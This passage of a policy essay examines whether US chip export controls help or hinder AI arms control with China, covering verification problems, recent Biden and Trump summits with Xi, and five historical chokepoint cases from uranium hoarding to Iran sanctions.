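Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning and drafts a phishing campaign at noon, while the inventory an inspector would check stays the same. A chip count therefore measures capacity but reveals almost nothing about use. It may also become a poorer measure of capacity as developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had reportedly trained for under $6 million. Dodge and Hochberg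 think R1 was almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, which would be another way around a limit on chips.

The register would also have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly hiding the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

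Export controls could help or harm such a scheme. They give American officials a reason and the legal power to trace chips, and the bills now before Congress would make companies track their chips abroad. But controls also encourage smuggling and encourage China to build chips that never appear in American records. If verification were the only aim, the United States might do better to sell chips to China openly, on condition that the buyers let inspectors count them.

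### Enough to verify, too little to exploit

Even perfect instruments would leave a political problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They ask why two rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though arming is expensive and an agreement could often preserve the same balance between them at lower cost.

In Coe and Vaynman's explanation, an agreement must let each side see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but the same access may show an enemy where the weapons are and how to defeat them. Lamberth and Scharre quote their sentence that transparency "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the other side could exploit in an arms race or war. If catching cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find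 this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

Some Cold War agreements escaped the trap because the superpowers could rely on their own intelligence gathering. A satellite could count missile silos without revealing how to build a missile. AI offers fewer opportunities of this kind. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file, so an inspector with full access could steal a copy of the model. Counting chips reveals much less, so it is easier to accept, but it can't show whether a developer is training a forbidden model. To find that out, inspectors would have to look at the training itself, and the risk of theft would return.

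Singer reports that governments have hesitated to join even technical exchanges on AI safety, out of the same fear of revealing something that strengthens a rival. He suggests that officials compare their general approaches to testing models but withhold the specific methods they use to provoke unsafe behaviour. Such exchanges could go ahead now, but they would verify nothing, so he also wants both countries to invest in verification tools.

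### Are two governments still enough?

Agreements are easier with fewer parties. Lamberth and Scharre note that during the Cold War, two superpowers could settle a matter between themselves or lead others into a wider treaty. Washington and Beijing are still the two governments that matter most for limiting the training of the most powerful models.

Other aims need more participants than Washington and Beijing. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and within weeks companies including Microsoft and Nvidia had added the model to their products. Once a model is public, two governments cannot control who uses it. Chip-based verification would also need cooperation from the countries that host data centres and the allies that make chips and chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act is straining cooperation with some of those allies. Washington may therefore need the same partners to verify an agreement with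 China as it needs to keep chips from China.

### A treaty, small steps or nothing

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, oppose AI arms control with China because they distrust Beijing's motives. They think China favours it because American courts would enforce a treaty that the Communist Party would ignore, and because China, being behind, would gain from slowing the United States down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They want the United States to deny China chips, tools, software and cloud access without seeking its consent.

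Their second reason depends on the first. A freeze that both countries obeyed would preserve the American lead, so slowing the leader helps China only if China cheats. Smuggling and rented compute, which they cite to show that nobody could enforce a treaty, also weaken the export controls they recommend. But leaky controls still slow China somewhat, whereas a treaty that only the United States obeyed would leave the United States worse off than no treaty. Their objection is therefore strong against an agreement that requires a large sacrifice and cannot be verified, but much weaker against a warning channel, which does little harm if the other side never uses it.

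Singer, who co-directs a programme on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, thinks a grand bargain is too ambitious while the two countries cannot agree on which risks are most serious. He recommends small agreements on extreme risks, crisis management and verification, each of which might make a larger one more credible. McNamara draws a similar idea from Cold War theory, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and then presses others to match it. He suggests the European Union for that role, since it trails in AI and cares less about military advantage. But a concession from a power that is already behind may give those ahead little reason to follow.

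These small steps are close to where Kissinger and Allison wanted to begin. The main difference is that Kissinger and Allison already had an international agency in mind as the eventual goal.

### Biden and Xi: talks under tightening controls

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, the occasion Kissinger and Allison had suggested. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, a result McNamara called "nebulous". On chips, Xi complained that American export controls hurt China's legitimate interests, according to the Chinese account. The American account has Biden saying he would keep preventing the use of advanced US technology to undermine US security. The October revisions to the chip controls took effect two days after the meeting.

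The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. US officials had told reporters beforehand that Washington's technology policies were not up for negotiation. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation took what its foreign ministry called a stern position on US restrictions against Chinese AI. The Americans had tried to keep chips separate from AI safety, but the Chinese treated the chip controls as part of the subject. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

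In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was more definite than anything from the earlier meetings, but it included no means of verification. On 2 December the Commerce Department widened the chip controls again, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. Neither government renounced the nuclear statement. Both had probably given up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision.

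### Trump and Xi: a channel, a dialogue and a promise

Washington had already relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides discussed shared AI safety standards but signed nothing, and that the US trade representative said chip controls had not come up. Fudan University (2026) nevertheless credited the visit with creating a more pragmatic framework for dialogue on AI. CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing was trying to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

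US officials cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. The relaxation had therefore given Washington surprisingly little to bargain with. China might still value access to stronger chips or to chipmaking tools, which Washington had not offered.

At the Washington summit in late September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the plan in their own statements. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,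 noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The leaders extended their trade truce by two months and left technology restrictions for later talks, so the summit did not change the chip controls.

Before the next meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

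That promise covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement and is correspondingly vaguer. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target or by approving a whole campaign that software then carries out, and an outside observer could hardly tell which had happened. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

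Washington tightened its chip controls with the new rule on rented compute in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The timing was partly due to domestic politics, as the administration had been closing loopholes since a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, earlier that month. Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that Beijing regards such measures as a natural part of the relationship and now fulfils its own promises step by step. Leaving some unfulfilled gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher.

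The two governments reached modest agreements on AI both while Washington was tightening chip controls and after it had loosened them, so the controls have not prevented such agreements. But none of the agreements limits the models that either country may train, and neither government has traded access to chips for such a limit. The timing of the agreements does not show whether the controls would prevent one that required a real sacrifice. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

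## Have chokepoints led to arms control or blocked it? Five historical cases

American and Chinese leaders have been discussing AI for only three years, too short a time to show whether chip controls help or hinder a serious agreement. Older cases cover longer periods, but they are hard to interpret because an agreement that follows coercion may have had other causes. Coercion can be credited with an agreement only if the target accepted limits to get relief.

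A chokepoint could help arms control in several ways. Its holder can offer to reopen it in return for limits on weapons. The holder can also use it to monitor the target, since the supplier of an essential input knows how much each buyer has. And if closing the chokepoint slows the target's weapons programme, negotiators have more time to reach a deal.

A chokepoint could also make arms control harder. The target may learn to make the product itself, which leaves the holder with nothing to offer. The target may also decide that the holder means to keep it weak even if it signs an agreement. Or the holder may value its advantage too much to trade it away. Even the benefits conflict, because a government has to keep the chokepoint closed to gain time but be willing to open it to get a bargain.

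The same four questions apply to each case. What did the holder withhold, and from whom? Did the target accept limits? Was relief part of the bargain? Did the agreement last?

### Uranium and the bomb

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to secure ore for American weapons and keep it from other countries, especially the Soviet Union, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The Trust's most important contract gave it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo.

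In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter of 3 December, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing uranium. But they held only 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that a government might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves thought Soviet ore would matter only if Moscow completely disregarded the expense, and Moscow went on to do so.

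Brown recounts that the American, British and Canadian leaders had declared in November 1945 that no country could monopolise atomic power. But the committee that oversaw the Trust soon reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of every deposit. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that the policy would stand at least until the powers reached a wider arrangement and gave adequate assurances. So the committee was prepared, in principle, to give up the chokepoint in return for an agreement.

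In 1946 an American group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed a world authority that would own the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons. The plan focused on uranium because nobody can make a bomb without it, however much they know, a point Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes from the historian Alex Wellerstein. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and arranging inspections afterwards. Neither government changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the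 Security Council blocked it.

The hoarding of uranium probably didn't decide the outcome. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure "overdetermined", citing conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust. They also warn against drawing lessons from the outcome of a single episode.

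The chokepoint gained some time. In spring 1945 the Soviet secret police could find only 430 tons of available ore. Mellor (2021) writes in *Soviet uranium boosters* that the shortage held up the bomb programme for the first few years after the war, until ore arrived from Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. The Red Army had occupied the Czech mines at Jáchymov in August 1945, according to the Historical Association. But diplomats made no use of the delay, because the talks had effectively failed by early 1947. Controlling the market also gave Washington little of the panopticon effect, because Soviet ore never passed through that market. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised Groves.

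### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its suppliers

The superpowers reached their main agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons after both had built large arsenals and neither could deny the other the technology. Between 1964 and 1966 they settled a dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO in a way that kept West Germany from having its own bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) credits that settlement with making the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Washington and Moscow were therefore offering access to other countries, not to each other.

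The nuclear powers organised their chokepoint only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, authorised secret talks among the main exporters, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A supplier group is a set of states that agree to withhold a technology from other states, whether or not those states consent.

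The Soviet Union was one of the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks), William Potter and Sarah Bidgood quote an American official who could not find any kind of nuclear export on which Soviet policy was less strict than American policy. The two governments worked together so closely that countries without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion". Their cooperation is the closest precedent for the United States and China jointly keeping a dangerous AI capability from everyone else.

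France was harder to persuade because it feared joining what would look like a "cartel" of nuclear haves. It joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The members agreed on guidelines in 1975, stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about the next steps, and resumed meeting after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced.

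India never signed the treaty. In 2008 the group exempted it from the usual export rules anyway, in return for inspections of its civil but not its military reactors. Members have since refused to let India join because it remains outside the treaty, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports. The suppliers reinforced an existing agreement but did not bring in India, whose test had prompted them to organise.

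### CoCom and détente

CoCom is the closest parallel to today's chip controls because the United States and its allies used it to withhold advanced technology from a rival superpower. It operated from 1949 to 1994 as a "gentlemen's agreement", and its members met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno doubt that it worked well. They quote CIA deputy director John McMahon, who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. They also cite a Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

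Neither number is conclusive, and both came from a department that wanted tight controls. If most of the technology came through spies, that may be because the controls had closed the legal routes. And in 1978 the director of the Defense Department's own export control effort put the American lead at only two to five years, which is hard to reconcile with the later calculation. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* takes the opposite view, concluding that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably delayed Soviet progress, but they put more weight on the Soviet economy's inability to absorb the technology its spies brought home, as with the copied chips that Miller describes.

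CoCom's effect on arms control is even harder to establish. In 1972 the two superpowers signed their first limits on strategic missiles and missile defences, and during the same decade CoCom's members granted thousands of exceptions to the controls each year. President Nixon intended to connect trade and arms control through what he called "linkage". *The New Balance in Asia* explains that Moscow would have to be reasonable about strategic arms, Vietnam and the Middle East to get what it wanted in trade. But according to the same account, Nixon thought the Soviet Union had reached rough parity in strategic weapons and was too strong to be "pushed around". Parity gave both governments a reason to limit missiles even without trade.

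Lind and Mastanduno write that State Department officials sometimes favoured easing the controls to encourage the Soviet Union to agree to arms control. Their evidence is a 2023 interview with one unnamed official from the Carter administration. The interview makes it likely that people in Washington considered such a trade, but it doesn't show that anyone offered it or that Moscow accepted.

Congress also made American promises of relief less believable. Kissinger recalled in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union from 400 people in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973, and that Moscow had promised 45,000. Senator Henry Jackson and his allies still wrote emigration conditions into the 1974 trade law, and the Soviet government then abandoned its trade agreement with Washington.

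After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed for tighter export controls, and the Senate never ratified the second strategic arms treaty. The invasion explains both, so the treaty's failure is not evidence that controls block agreements. Arms control advanced under tight controls as well as loose ones. The superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, the same year Washington was furious with Toshiba for selling restricted milling machines to the Soviet Union.

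CoCom's worst effect was to strain relations between allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions on the Soviet Union to European companies working on a gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. The MATCH Act could provoke a similar dispute.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is much looser. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and targets no particular country. Members share a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to sell. EUV machines are on the list, but no member is required to withhold them from anyone. Russia has used its seat to obstruct updates, which is one reason Washington built its chip controls through separate deals with allies.

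### Chemical weapons: controls that stayed after the treaty

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and it had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. In 1985, mostly Western governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate their controls on such chemicals. Eight years later, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris, which bans the weapons outright.

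Negotiations began long before the Group existed, so the order of events is misleading. McCormack, in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, counts more than twenty years of discussions before the signing. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest stockpiles, and neither needed the ingredients the Group was withholding. Iraq gave up its weapons under UN inspection after losing the 1991 Gulf War. Supplier controls may have kept the problem from growing during the negotiations, but they didn't push the main possessors into the treaty.

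They did cause a dispute about what treaty members should get in return. Article XI promises trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. In August 1992, to win over developing countries, the Group's members pledged to review their restrictions "with the aim of removing such measures" for states that fully complied. The British government was already hedging that November, when it told Parliament that the Group would review its work but that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard, 1992).

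By 1994 the Australia Group was arguing that the Chemical Weapons Convention required export licensing, since Article I forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons. Critics such as Iran and Cuba saw the Group as rich exporters overriding an agreement that everyone had signed. The Acronym Institute noted in 2002 that the Group expected complaints about its elite position in the world market. The Group still exists, and *Australia's National Statement for CSP 28* (2023) recommends its list of controlled chemicals to all members of the treaty.

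The exporters have a good security argument. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and its forces used sarin in 2017, so membership does not prove that a buyer is safe. But the 1992 pledge covered only states in full compliance, and the Group could have kept its controls on Syria while lifting them for others. The treaty has lasted despite the dispute. A government that offers to lift export controls in return for arms limits in future will still have to explain why its promise is more reliable than the Group's was.

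### Missiles: a pledge that China made three times

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a supplier group that seven Western governments founded in 1987. It restricts the export of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member, and American intelligence suspected it of selling M-11 missiles to Pakistan.

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush restricted exports of satellites and high-speed computers to China and sanctioned two Chinese companies. The satellite restrictions gave Washington leverage because China wanted to sell launches on its rockets, and most commercial satellites that needed launching were American or contained American parts. That November China said it would observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It confirmed this in writing in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions the next month.

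American officials then concluded that China had sent M-11 components to Pakistan, and imposed sanctions again in August 1993. In October 1994 China promised not to export missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the regime's limits. This wording was meant to cover the M-11, whose advertised range was just below those limits. Washington again lifted the sanctions. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and the United States waived penalties for past sales and agreed to resume processing satellite licences. Less than a year later, it imposed new sanctions over Pakistan.

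Of the five cases, this one has the clearest sequence of denial, pledge and relief, and it happened more than once, so coincidence is unlikely. China also published its own missile export rules in 2002, which outlasted the bargaining. But compliance was poor. Chinese companies kept supplying parts and know-how, and Washington was still sanctioning suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in 2024. The limits covered only China's exports, not its own arsenal.

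The leverage did not last either. After a scandal in the late 1990s over American companies that had helped China improve its rockets, Congress tightened satellite licensing so much that Chinese launches of American satellites ended. Foreign manufacturers designed satellites without American parts, and Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005.

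### Iran and the problem of credible relief

Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT in March 2012, and in July the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. The United States threatened foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments. Iran's crude exports roughly halved. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the sanctions. His government signed an interim deal that November and a full one in July 2015.

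Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to admit inspectors. In January 2016 the United States, the EU and the UN lifted their nuclear sanctions, and SWIFT soon reconnected most of the banks.

Defenders of the sanctions point to this timing and to Rouhani's campaign. Sceptics reply that Iran had offered European negotiators limits on enrichment in 2005, before it was enriching on a large scale, and that it installed most of its centrifuges while sanctions were growing. They think the breakthrough came when President Obama dropped the demand that Iran enrich no uranium. American officials had also begun secret talks with Iran in Oman before Rouhani's election.

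The two explanations are compatible. Sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain, and the American concession made the terms acceptable. The deal undoubtedly required sanctions relief, since its text pairs the limits on Iran with the lifting of particular sanctions. But we can't show that the sanctions produced better terms than Iran might have accepted a decade earlier.

International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. When President Biden tried to revive the agreement, Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, and he couldn't give one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the process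 for restoring UN sanctions, which came back into force in late September. In October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. A target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. American presidents struggle to give this assurance because a successor can withdraw it and Congress can impose new penalties, as it did in 1974.

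Financial chokepoints are also hard to reopen because they depend on private banks, which governments can frighten away but cannot bring back with reassurance alone. After January 2016, many European banks still refused Iranian business because other American sanctions remained and a mistake could cost them billions of dollars. In April 2016, Iran's central bank governor complained that his country had gained almost nothing.

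Relief from chip controls can be more credible than relief from banking sanctions, because a country that has received a shipment of processors keeps them even if the next president changes the policy. But the seller loses leverage over the buyer once it delivers the processors, so it would want to ship them in stages as the buyer carried out its side of the agreement. Rented compute or servicing for chipmaking machines would be as easy to withdraw as access to SWIFT.

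### The record and its limits

The nuclear case takes up two rows because the uranium monopoly and the suppliers' group had different targets.

| Case | Withheld from whom | Did the target accept limits? | Was relief part of the bargain? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: uranium, 1944–49 | Ore, from the Soviet Union | No | Offered only within a plan Moscow rejected | No agreement |
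| Nuclear: suppliers' group, from 1974 | Sensitive technology, from India and others | India refused the treaty | India later got an exemption for partial inspections | The treaty and the group survive |
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Advanced technology, from the Soviet bloc | Yes, on missiles, but probably because of parity | Intended under Nixon; no proven exchange | Some treaties lasted decades |
| Chemical weapons, from 1985 | Ingredients, from Iraq and others | Iraq did, after military defeat | Promised to treaty members, largely withheld | Yes, with violations |
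| Missiles, 1991–2000 | Satellites and computers, from China | Yes, on exports | Yes, three times | Partly; China kept its pledges poorly |
| Iran, 2012–25 | Banking and oil sales, from Iran | Yes | Yes | Limits held fully for about three years |

Five cases are too few to establish a success rate, especially since each was chosen because it involves both a chokepoint and a negotiation. This selection leaves out agreements that needed no chokepoint, such as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and coercion that ended in war. In 1941, for example, the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain its expansion in Asia, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later.

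The cases also differ from the US–China contest over AI in what the target had to give up. Targets clearly accepted limits in exchange for relief twice. One was a much weaker country, and the other was China, which accepted limits on its sales to others. The Soviet Union is the only target here that was a rival superpower asked to limit its own most important weapons, and there is no proof that it ever did so in exchange for technology.
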